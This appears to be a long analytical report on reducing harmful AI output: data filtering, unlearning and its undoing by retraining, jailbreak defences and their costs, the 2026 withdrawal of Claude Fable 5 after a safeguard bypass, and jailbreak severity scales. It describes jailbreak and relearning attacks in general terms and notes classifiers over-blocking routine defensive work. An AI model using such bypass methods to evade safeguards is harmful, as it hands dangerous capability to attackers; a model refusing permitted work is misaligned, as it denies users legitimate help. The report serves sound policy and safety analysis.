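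The trend may not continue. Rathi and Radford warn that a capable enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through, and Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, have the same worry about mislabelled text. One result from a much larger model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, is already discouraging. OpenAI said it had filtered the model's training data for harmful content, especially "hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (Fortune, 2025), but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite a study that found the filtering ineffective. Developers publish so little about what they remove that it's hard for outsiders to say what went wrong. Some don't yet filter for specific dangers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing personal data and not-safe-for-work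 content, and leaves filters for individual harms to future training.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) make filtering look much more fragile. They filtered medical text from the training data of a model with about a billion parameters, then trained the model on medical papers. After only about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel, it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. In another version, they also took one step after every 50 ordinary training steps to make the model worse at predicting the removed text. Undoing this took 2.09 million tokens, about twenty times as many.

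In one study 100,000 tokens undid filtering, while in another 300 million did not. The studies used different models and topics, but the difference in what they measured probably matters more. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicted medical papers, so some of the quick recovery may have come from learning how such papers are written. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model knew particular facts, which is closer to what an attacker needs.

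### Rare facts and ordinary words

Filtering training data can greatly reduce the harms that depend on rare, precise knowledge. Casper and colleagues conclude from existing research that it works for whole fields of science or engineering, but doesn't durably prevent toxic language or compliance with harmful requests. In some experiments, models that had seen less toxic text were easier to manipulate into producing it, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suspect filtering works better on knowledge than on tendencies such as rudeness because a fact comes from a small number of documents, while a tendency can emerge without any precise knowledge.

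Rathi and Radford offer a more specific explanation. A model trained without medical text can learn to refuse medical questions simply because they are unfamiliar. With one version of their filtering, a model refused these questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model did. But an insult is made of words that the model's training data contains thousands of times in harmless sentences, so unfamiliarity doesn't help the model recognize it.

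The same goes for many of the replies that do the most damage to people in distress. A chatbot needs no rare facts to agree with someone that their life is hopeless. Manipulation relies on understanding what people want and fear, and a chatbot without that understanding would also be bad at comforting anyone. Coding is harder to classify because exploiting a software flaw takes specialised knowledge, but so does fixing it. Casper and colleagues call it an open question whether filtering can limit one without the other.

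### Deleting knowledge after training

Training a new model for every change to the filter would be very expensive. Deleting knowledge from a finished model, which researchers call unlearning, would be more convenient. Unlearning often appears to work until a little more training brings the knowledge back.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether unlearning removes knowledge or only hides it. They took a model that had supposedly unlearned a set of facts, retrained it on some of them, and asked it about the others, which nobody could have worked out from the retraining facts. The model should have failed if the information was gone, but it recovered 88% of its original accuracy.

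Later work has mostly agreed. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) cites an experiment in which training on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities that one popular method had suppressed. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) notes that harmless retraining can undo unlearning by accident. Developers often report that their new methods withstand training on thousands of examples, but Casper and colleagues say that even the best methods last only several hundred steps when other teams attack them. Unlearning is no more reliable for behaviour than for knowledge. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) warns that toxic behaviour can disappear and then come back under attack.

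These are mostly attacks on the weights, which the user of a hosted chatbot can't access. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) found that none of the methods tested survived malicious retraining, but that a company that lets customers retrain its model through a service could easily delete the knowledge again afterwards. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, circuit breaking did about as well as filtering against attacks that used only prompts. So unlearning could be a useful extra safeguard on a hosted model, though a developer shouldn't assume the knowledge is gone.

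Unlearning can also worsen answers to innocent questions. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, some methods teach the model to treat words from the forbidden topic as triggers, so its answers get worse whenever those words appear. A student who mentions a virus in passing might get a bad answer to a question about something else.

### Banning only one topic

Developers may fail because they forbid too much at once. In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tried only to stop a chatbot from helping someone make a bomb. Human graders counted a reply as a failure only if it went well beyond Wikipedia and had enough detail for a middle-school pupil to build a lethal device.

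Researchers tested sixteen defences, and each failed against at least one kind of attack. Seven were chatbots with ordinary safety training, three were versions of GPT-3.5 that the researchers had trained further on thousands of known attacks, five were existing classifiers, and one was a classifier of their own.

The extra training worked well on attacks similar to those in the training set. On a different kind of request, the three versions of GPT-3.5 gave forbidden help in 10%, 50% and 60% of replies. These figures are rough because they come from only ten replies per version. The researchers' own classifier stopped all but one of 321 published jailbreaks, a failure rate of 0.3%. But that one jailbreak worked consistently, so anyone who found it could keep using it.

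The test was harsh in some ways. Wang and colleagues assumed that attackers could see the classifiers' instructions, which customers normally can't, and they counted a chatbot as broken after a single successful attack. The models are also old now. Concentrating safeguards on one topic has clearly helped since then. The UK AI Security Institute's testers needed hours to get past the safeguards on biology, but minutes on other topics.

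Still, the result is bad news for broader bans. A defence that covers everything has to cover bombs too, so the general problem can't be easier than this one. Suppose that a developer got each of sixteen policy areas to the point where a given attacker had only a 1% chance of breaking it. If the areas were independent, the chance that all sixteen would hold is

0.99¹⁶ ≈ 85%

Wang and colleagues narrowed the ban, but the model could still talk about anything else, and users could still type anything. A developer could instead narrow what the chatbot can do. If a railway company's assistant can only choose from 500 answers that its staff have approved, its harmful-output rate could be zero, provided that the staff checked the answers properly. This would cover insults, manipulation and bad advice about self-harm as well as instructions for making weapons. But the assistant couldn't help with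 an essay, or even with a question about trains that the staff hadn't thought of.

### Checking who is asking

A developer can also keep the general model and restrict who can use its most dangerous abilities. In February, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot that gives vetted security professionals more freedom, alongside stronger basic safeguards for everyone. In April, the company released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive model for these users. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who can use them. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports plans to expand the programme to thousands of people and hundreds of teams.

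Verification works by reducing the share of uses that come from attackers. Suppose that share is 1 in 100,000, and attackers succeed half the time, doing $1 million of damage with each success. By Amer and colleagues' formula, the expected damage is then at least $5 per use. If vetting cuts the share to 1 in 10 million, the expected damage falls to 10 cents, even if vetted users face no safeguards and attackers among them always succeed. It returns to $5 if vetted users get a more powerful model that could do fifty times as much damage. OpenAI seems to have something similar in mind in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), where it says that access should scale with "trust, validation, and safeguards".

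The calculation covers only the people inside the programme. The developer can now set stricter rules on weapons and hacking for everyone else, since professionals can get access through the programme, but hobbyists and small companies may lose abilities they used to have. Vetting also doesn't stop someone who steals a professional's account. It does little to prevent insults, manipulation or help with self-harm, because these happen in ordinary conversations that need no special access.

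Verified access fits well with filtering. Rathi and Radford suggest offering a filtered model to the public and a full one to trusted users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could give everyone a filtered model and let trusted users connect it to a database of the missing knowledge. A filtered model's ability to use facts from its prompt is an advantage here.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried to produce models with and without sensitive knowledge from a single training run. They added a small removable module to the network for each sensitive subject, such as virology, and trained the model so that most of what it learned about that subject went into its module. Deleting the module removed the knowledge about as well as filtering the training data would have, while trusted users could be given the full model with the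 module left in. With four modules, one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 possible versions of the model.

The method also worked better when labels were missing. When the researchers labelled only half of the data, a filtered model was about as good at the forbidden subjects as an ordinary model 85% of the way through its training. For a model with modules, the figure was 60%. That is still a lot of forbidden knowledge, but the difference could be important because a developer will never label a real training set perfectly.

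The largest model in these experiments had 5 billion parameters. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that the company, which collaborated on the research, hasn't used the method in any Claude model and may never do so. It also acknowledges that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. Hacking could well be one of them. Roland and colleagues included a cybersecurity module, but they measured how well the model predicted research papers on the subject, not whether it could break into computer systems. A model without the knowledge in those papers would still have learned to program from ordinary code, and a good programmer can find security flaws without having read the research.

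## Should one successful jailbreak be enough to withdraw a model?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with its hacking ability intact and relied on safeguards to keep the public from using that ability. Researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards, and on 12 June 2026, three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to shut the model down for everyone. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique. Anthropic still expected people to find others, but officials accepted a model that people could probably still jailbreak.

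### Three days on the market

In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, its first model of this class, only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software. It hoped to offer the same abilities to everyone once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse. When it launched Fable 5 on 9 June, it said those safeguards were ready. An outside partner had sent the model harmful requests about cyberattacks, both plainly and with 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and the model had complied with none of them.

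In the same post, Anthropic admitted that completely preventing universal jailbreaks was "likely impossible". It aimed to make finding them take so much time and effort that it could detect them before anyone used them at scale. Outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding faults, had searched for over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, that result is still compatible with a rate as high as one per 333 hours of searching, which 333 people of similar skill could do in an hour. The UK AI Security Institute had already made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing.

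Soon after the launch, a hacker who goes by Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 and posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It argued that Pliny had overcome the model's own refusals but not the separate classifiers that guard against the worst harms. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) nevertheless treats the bypass as fact.

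### The order of 12 June

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that people could get past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had a financial reason to keep quiet. A person familiar with Amazon's side of the discussions said the administration had asked the company for feedback (Cai and Haslett, *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, 2026). At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

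Officials spent Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, and the two sides describe that day very differently. Anthropic's side says the government called at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and would not explain the threat. A senior White House official said the administration had been "begging them for hours" and that export controls were "a last resort", according to a Politico report quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Both accounts come mostly from anonymous sources.

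Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined three calls with officials and argued that the bypass was specific and less dangerous than a jailbreak that removed the safeguards altogether. The officials were not persuaded, and shortly after 5 pm the Commerce Department sent a letter barring any foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without the department's approval. The ban also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

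The order was an odd remedy for a jailbreak. As written, it would have let any American keep using the bypass. It also covered Mythos 5, whose vetted customers didn't need to jailbreak it because Anthropic had already lifted the model's cybersecurity safeguards for them.

The order makes more sense if officials were also worried about who already had the models. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company (Fortune, 2026). The claim about officials' motives comes from one anonymous source, but if it is right, the jailbreak was only part of the reason for the order.

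Amrith Ramkumar of the Wall Street Journal also pointed out, in a PBS segment by Sy and Hudgins, that the Defense Department had classified Anthropic as a supply chain risk a few months earlier, after a dispute over how the Pentagon could use its AI. In CyberScoop, Senator Mark Warner questioned whether "objective national security concerns or something else" lay behind the order. The government might have treated another company differently, so this case is an imperfect test of a zero-jailbreak standard.

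### The case for pulling the model

The government's main premise came from Anthropic itself. At launch, Anthropic described a "substantial risk of uplift to malicious actors" from models of this class, and it later said that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same underlying model. If its safeguards failed completely, anyone with a subscription would have that ability, and many of the people who wanted it would be criminals seeking money.

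Jailbreaking a weaker model can release only the capabilities that model has. This is why an administration official could tell Axios that the government did not regard other models as national security threats, since none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. By December 2025, AISI had broken the safeguards of every model it had tested, and nobody withdrew those models. Officials were applying a much stricter standard to one unusually capable model. A standard that gets stricter as capability increases is easier to defend than a rule that any jailbreak is enough to withdraw a model.

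A harmless demonstration also doesn't prove that a bypass is harmless, just as someone could show that they can open a bank vault by taking out only a pen. According to Fortune (2026), officials maintained that the bypass gave access to dangerous hacking abilities. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) goes further, reporting that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that opened the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. A White House official also told Cai and Haslett that the administration had run Amazon's findings past the National Security Agency and felt it had "proof". That would be important evidence if the agency had tried the bypass on difficult targets. But the official was anonymous and could have meant only that the agency had read Amazon's report.

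The government also had to decide quickly, before anyone could settle the technical question. Let q be the probability that the bypass really does release the model's full hacking ability. Let H be the extra harm per day if it does and the model stays online, and C the daily cost of taking the model offline. Then withdrawal is worthwhile as long as

q × H > C

Suppose, with invented figures, that H is $1 billion and C is $20 million. Withdrawal would be worthwhile if q were above 2%. On that Friday, an official who had Amazon's report and only the developer's word against it could reasonably have put q at 10%. If a week of testing then lowered q to 1%, restoring the model would be justified.

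So the government had a better case for a quick shutdown than for one that lasted 18 days. By the same formula, withdrawing a model over any jailbreak would be right only if C were zero. In this case C was above zero, partly because the shutdown affected people who defend computer systems. Even the users of Mythos 5, whom Anthropic had chosen because they protect important software, lost access for two weeks or more.

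### Anthropic's reply

H should include only harm that people couldn't do with other tools, and Anthropic argued that this harm was close to zero. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued on the day of the order, the company said it had seen the technique reveal a small number of minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

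Anthropic later reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same flaws. In one case, Amazon's researchers had also obtained code showing how to exploit a flaw. All eight other models that Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much less capable model. Kimi is open-source, so withdrawing Fable 5 could not have kept this kind of help from anyone.

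These were Anthropic's own tests, but outside experts came to similar conclusions. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line with what's actually in the research report". Anthropic had given her the report, and a company under pressure may choose readers it expects to be sympathetic. However, Ramkumar said many of the cybersecurity experts who had seen the report thought the government had overreacted.

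Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, led an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. According to SC Media, the letter calls Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting software flaws. This argument is awkward for Anthropic, which had been saying that Mythos 5 was better at this than any other model. If the signatories are right, Anthropic exaggerated the danger its safeguards were meant to contain, but if Anthropic is right, the signatories underestimated what a complete bypass would release.

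Anthropic argued that Mythos 5 does have unique abilities but that Amazon's technique didn't reach them. This is the central factual question in the dispute, and someone could test it directly by using the technique on tasks that only Mythos 5 can do. Unnamed officials claim that the technique exposed all of these abilities, but four days after the order, Ramkumar said that the officials had released very little about what Amazon had found. On the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger case.

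The company also objected to the precedent, saying that finding one narrow potential jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a product with hundreds of millions of users. The same standard, it said, would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. It suspected that "perfect jailbreak resistance is not currently possible for any model provider". Anthropic had an interest in saying so, but it had said almost the same thing at launch, before it had a jailbreak to explain. The mathematical arguments don't prove the claim for real products, but testers have broken every system they have tried, which is good evidence for it.

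The prediction of a halt in releases is too strong if the government's standard covers only models at least as capable as Mythos, since companies could still release weaker ones. But frontier developers compete to build more capable models, so the standard would eventually apply to all of these developers.

A rule that one jailbreak is enough to withdraw a model would also give developers no credit for reducing the number of jailbreaks. 0DIN, a company that runs a bug bounty for AI models, counted 130 working jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5. The shutdown interrupted 0DIN's tests, so 11 is a minimum. Even if the true number were 30, Fable 5 would have about a third as many as Opus 4.8. The government took Fable 5 off the market and left the other two on sale. That could be sensible, given how much more Fable 5 can do, but the number of jailbreaks can't justify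 it.

### What counts as a jailbreak

The two sides disagreed about what counted as a jailbreak. When Anthropic dismissed Pliny's claims, it told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak has to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. On 12 June, it called Amazon's finding a "narrow potential jailbreak". By the end of the month, it called every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported so far "minor". In *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*, Ma (2026) reports that one cybersecurity executive rejected the term completely and described the research as defensive.

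Anthropic's first definition counts a bypass as a jailbreak only when the result is dangerous. That is too convenient for a developer, because a company could truthfully report no jailbreaks while users got past its safeguards every day. Anthropic's later usage is better because it counts the bypass as a jailbreak and then rates it by how much the user gained. A minor jailbreak gets an answer to a request that the classifiers block only as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets help with a specific dangerous task, and universal jailbreaks are the most serious.

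Counting every bypass causes the opposite problem, because the count then depends on how much the developer tries to block. One version of a model might block only requests to write ransomware and similar tools, while a second also blocks all questions about computer security as a precaution. A user who gets the second version to explain how to secure a home router has bypassed its safeguards, but the first version would have answered without a jailbreak. The more cautious version will therefore have more jailbreaks, and its developer could eliminate many of them by allowing more requests.

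Anthropic says it had made Fable 5 block much more than usual, including routine defensive work, and that Amazon found a way to get the model to do some of that work. If so, the government withdrew the model because a safeguard failed to block requests that were safe to answer.

A demand for zero jailbreaks therefore means little until someone defines "jailbreak". As of June, Fable 5 had no known universal jailbreaks, but it certainly had some bypasses.

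### How it ended

Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, even though it has fewer safeguards. The government approved its return to a set of US organisations on 26 June, four days before it lifted the controls on both models. Officials were evidently willing to let people they trusted use unguarded hacking abilities.

For Fable 5, the fix was the new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. That still isn't zero, even for the one technique it was designed to stop, and a determined user can try more than once. Anthropic also says the model's answers in the remaining cases aren't detailed enough to help an attacker, but nobody outside the company has publicly confirmed this.

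The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Moussouris complained about "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders", and argued that software flaws remain even when a model becomes less willing to look for them. If Anthropic is right that weaker models can do everything in Amazon's report, the new classifier made Fable 5 less useful to defenders while barely hindering attackers. It may still have been worth it to Anthropic because it helped get the product back on sale.

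Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Anthropic described its commitments more specifically. It will give officials early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will also tell officials about significant jailbreaks and provide staff and computing power for joint research. In addition, it began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity.

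These commitments cover how Anthropic will find and handle failures, but none limits how many there can be. Willison quoted a news report of a condition that the company's models "can't be jailbroken", but neither Lutnick nor Anthropic listed it when describing the settlement. Anthropic repeated on 30 June that full resistance was probably impossible, and the government let it put the model back on sale the next day.

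Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Only Anthropic has reported this verdict, and it fits badly with the government's explanation of the order. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members pressed him on who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI (S&P Global, 2026). If CAISI thought the original safeguards were that strong, it is hard to see why its analysis would support a shutdown. It may have formed that opinion only after the order, or it may have assessed the model's danger rather than the strength of the safeguards.

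### What the next developer can expect

In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce". The truce did not produce a rule about how many jailbreaks, or how serious, would justify withdrawing a model.

A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown "would have never happened" if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated. On this account, the company's response to the jailbreak led to the shutdown. Anthropic's side denies that it ever refused to fix anything and says it had no details when the government first called. A developer can't repair an unspecified flaw in 90 minutes, but it can take a model offline while it finds out more.

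Punishing developers for responding slowly to a jailbreak is more reasonable than punishing them for the first jailbreak, because they can prepare to respond quickly but can't guarantee that nobody will ever find a bypass. They can keep staff on call, agree in advance on who may suspend a model, and practise suspending it. But the response standard needs to be public before an emergency, with a deadline that depends on the severity of the problem and a minimum amount of evidence that officials must share.

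Kessler made no such promise. He confirmed that the order had not gone through interagency review and said that none was required. He expects more rules on frontier releases, but told the committee he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". For now, the main framework is an executive order from early June, which asks developers to volunteer their models for government testing up to 30 days before release. Kessler said companies now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow that path. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

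Anthropic has called for a law that would let the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process, with the same rules for every frontier developer. Meanwhile, it released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 later in the year under the same arrangement that had caused the trouble, with each model sharing its weights with a less restricted Mythos model. Anthropic therefore still relies on safeguards that it expects people to break eventually to keep the strongest hacking abilities from the public.

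## What should "close to zero" mean?

Fable 5 went back on sale before anyone had agreed how many failures would be too many, or how serious they would have to be. A developer that promises to bring harmful output "close to zero" could have any of these measures in mind:

| What the developer measures | An invented target |
|---|---|
| Rate on a fixed test | Fewer than 1% of the attacks in the test produce harmful output |
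| Effort to break the safeguards | A specialist needs more than 200 hours to find a universal jailbreak |
| Severity of what gets through | No jailbreak rated "high" or worse stays open for more than a week |
| Expected harm | The model adds less than $50 million a year to expected damage |
| Safety case | A written argument shows that the added risk stays below a stated threshold |

A model that fails on 0.5% of the attacks in a test meets the first target, but it badly misses the second if all those failures come from one jailbreak that anyone could find in ten minutes.

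### A rate on a fixed test

Developers and outside testers publish rates more often than any other measure, mainly because rates make models easy to compare. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds, for 54 models. On requests for help with chemical weapons, the chance was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, both from November 2026. If attempts were independent, someone would need about 49 attempts for an even chance of success against Astra and about 12 against Neon. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private to keep them out of models' training data.

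Even a private test can't include attacks that no one has invented yet. A developer may also train a chatbot to resist the kinds of attack that testers use without making it better at resisting others.

MLCommons, a consortium that makes AI benchmarks, reports a "Resilience Gap", the difference between a model's safety score on ordinary prompts and its score under attack. The gap shows how much a model's safety depends on users behaving well, but it can mislead when quoted alone. Suppose a model is safe on 99% of ordinary prompts and 80% of attacks, a gap of 19 points. If the next version is safe on only 85% of ordinary prompts and its score under attack stays the same, the gap shrinks to 5 points even though the model has become less safe.

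### Two harms at the same rate

A rate also counts every failure equally. Suppose a chatbot complies with one harmful request in a thousand, whatever the subject. If it receives 100 million requests for abusive insults and 1,000 for crucial help with a weapon in a year, it will write about 100,000 insults and give crucial help with a weapon about once.

Suppose also that an average insult does $10 worth of harm, and that the one reply about the weapon raises the chance of an attack by one percentage point. If the attack would do $100 billion of damage, the expected harm in each category is

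insults: 100,000 × $10 = $1 million

weapon: 1 × 0.01 × $100 billion = $1 billion

To bring the weapon figure down to $1 million, the developer would have to cut that failure rate to one in a million. Holding insults to the same standard would prevent at most another $1 million of harm. If it also meant wrongly blocking 20 million harmless messages, at a cost to users of 50 cents each, it would do $10 million of damage, so the right target for weapons would be too strict for insults.

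A developer trying to lower a combined rate would work on the insults and neglect the more serious weapon failure. Eliminating the weapon failure would reduce total failures by only 0.001%, while halving the insults would reduce them by about half. The developer needs a separate target for each kind of harm.

### The price of breaking in

The UK AI Security Institute's testers measure effort in hours, while *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, measures it in dollars. FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into their basic parts and built a toolkit that recombines the parts automatically. It then sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models and calculated how much an attacker using the toolkit would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in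 one domain, such as biological or cyber attacks.

Getting harmful information in every domain cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Grok 4.5, $24 was enough to get it in cybersecurity alone. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

A price is easier to interpret than a rate because readers can compare it with what attackers can afford. A price of $14,000 is less reassuring than it looks, because *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the "novice" whom safeguards should stop has up to $30,000. The true price for the two best models may be far higher than $14,000, but the test can't show that.

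The price also applies only to people who use this toolkit. FAR.AI acknowledges that an expert who learns from each attempt could find many more jailbreaks, and that for some models expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. Once someone posts a jailbreak online, others can use it without paying to find one themselves.

Attackers can also choose which model to attack. If four companies' models can give the same dangerous help and one costs $58 to break, the safeguards on the other three do little to keep that help from the public.

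### Rating what gets through

In July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for jailbreaks that release hacking abilities. It calls the scale Cyber Jailbreak Severity, or CJS. It runs from CJS-0 ("informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 ("critical"), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
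|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers could do as much with tools they already have | The model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | It works on a single software flaw | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted person is keeping it confidential | It is already public |

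Capability gain concerns skill at hacking and ease of weaponisation concerns skill at using chatbots, so a jailbreak that only a prompting expert can operate might still give that expert hacking abilities far beyond their own.

The reviewers add up the four scores to get a level. Adding may seem odd, since ease of use hardly matters if the jailbreak releases nothing of value. But the scale is roughly logarithmic, and adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the quantities themselves:

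log(a × b) = log a + log b

Anthropic rates a jailbreak CJS-0 if it provides no capability gain, however public or easy it is.

Reviewers can raise the calculated level but can't lower it. They might raise it, for instance, if the jailbreak has already revealed an unknown critical flaw in widely used software or if the developer has no quick way to fix the jailbreak. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives Anthropic's examples from the two ends of the scale: a publicly shared prompt that switches off safe behaviour for many kinds of attack (CJS-4) and a basic database attack like those in common tutorials (CJS-0).

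One of Anthropic's examples is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software, which became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw. The model does the same thing in both cases, but attackers no longer need it to find the flaw.

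This way of rating jailbreaks makes sense for deciding what to fix first, but it is less suitable for judging whether the industry as a whole is getting safer. If two companies release equally dangerous models with equally weak safeguards, a jailbreak of either one gives attackers nothing they couldn't get from the other. Both jailbreaks would rate CJS-0, even though attackers could do much more than before either model came out.

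The scale would not have settled the dispute over Fable 5 either. Amazon's technique would rate CJS-0 if Anthropic's account of what it released is right, and near the top if the officials' account is right. A shared scale helps only if both sides can see and test the evidence.

*Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the newsletter Resilient Cyber, compares the draft with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which has rated software flaws from 0 to 10 for nearly two decades. It cites research in which fixing flaws in order of CVSS severity alone was no better than picking them at random, because severity doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach it. The article predicts the same problem with jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a much smaller risk on a customer-service chatbot than on an agent that controls a company's servers, but the four axes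 don't cover what the model has access to.

The newsletter also doubts that people will trust a scale run by the companies whose models it rates. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave reports that the labs listen to findings but contest their severity and decide alone how quickly to update their safeguards. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. Resilient Cyber would prefer a scale from OWASP, a nonprofit known for its rankings of software risks. The newsletter's author helped found that project, as did people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so it wouldn't be fully independent of the companies either.

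In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, proposed its own rating system. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). A common scale would keep each company from inventing its own, but the companies would still be rating themselves.

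Anthropic's draft covers only hacking, and its axes would need changes for other harms. It rates jailbreaks highest on capability gain when they help experts. With biological weapons, developers worry a great deal about novices, who may lack the knowledge that experts already have. Capability gain has no clear meaning when a chatbot encourages someone's despair.

### From effort to expected harm

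The calculation for the insults and the weapon is a simple case of a general formula:

expected added harm = attempts × success rate × uplift × damage

Here, the success rate is the share of attempts that get past the safeguards, and uplift is how much the model's help then raises the chance that the person causes the harm. A company or a government can compare the resulting expected harm with the cost of a safeguard or the benefits of a model. The calculation also includes protection outside the model. If a vaccine halves the damage that a disease could do, the expected harm halves too, even though the chatbot's safeguards are as easy to get past as before.

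The success rate is the awkward part, because it depends on how long each attempt lasts. Clymer and colleagues use time instead. They estimate how long people are willing to spend on a harmful project, how their chance of success grows with time, and how much time the safeguards add. The yearly risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year and D is the damage from each success. The function p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t, and f(t) describes how the time people are willing to spend is distributed. The integral is just the average chance of success over everyone who tries.

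In this model, safeguards leave the chatbot's knowledge unchanged and delay people's access to it. If a user could get the answers to r requests in r/Q days from an unguarded model, and evading the safeguards for those requests takes another E(r) days, then

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

So the user reaches the same chance of success, but later, and many people will have given up by then.

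Suppose 100 people a year attempt something that would do $100 million of damage. With an unguarded chatbot, anyone who works at it for 100 days has a 20% chance of success, and ten of the 100 are that persistent. On average, two succeed, and the expected damage is $200 million a year. Now suppose evading the safeguards takes another 60 days, and only two of the 100 would keep going for 160 days. The average number of successes falls to 0.4, and the expected damage to $40 million. If the expected damage without the chatbot is $10 million a year, the guarded chatbot adds $30 million.

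In this example, the safeguards prevent 80% of the damage, but they would completely fail a test of whether they can be broken, because anyone persistent enough eventually gets past them.

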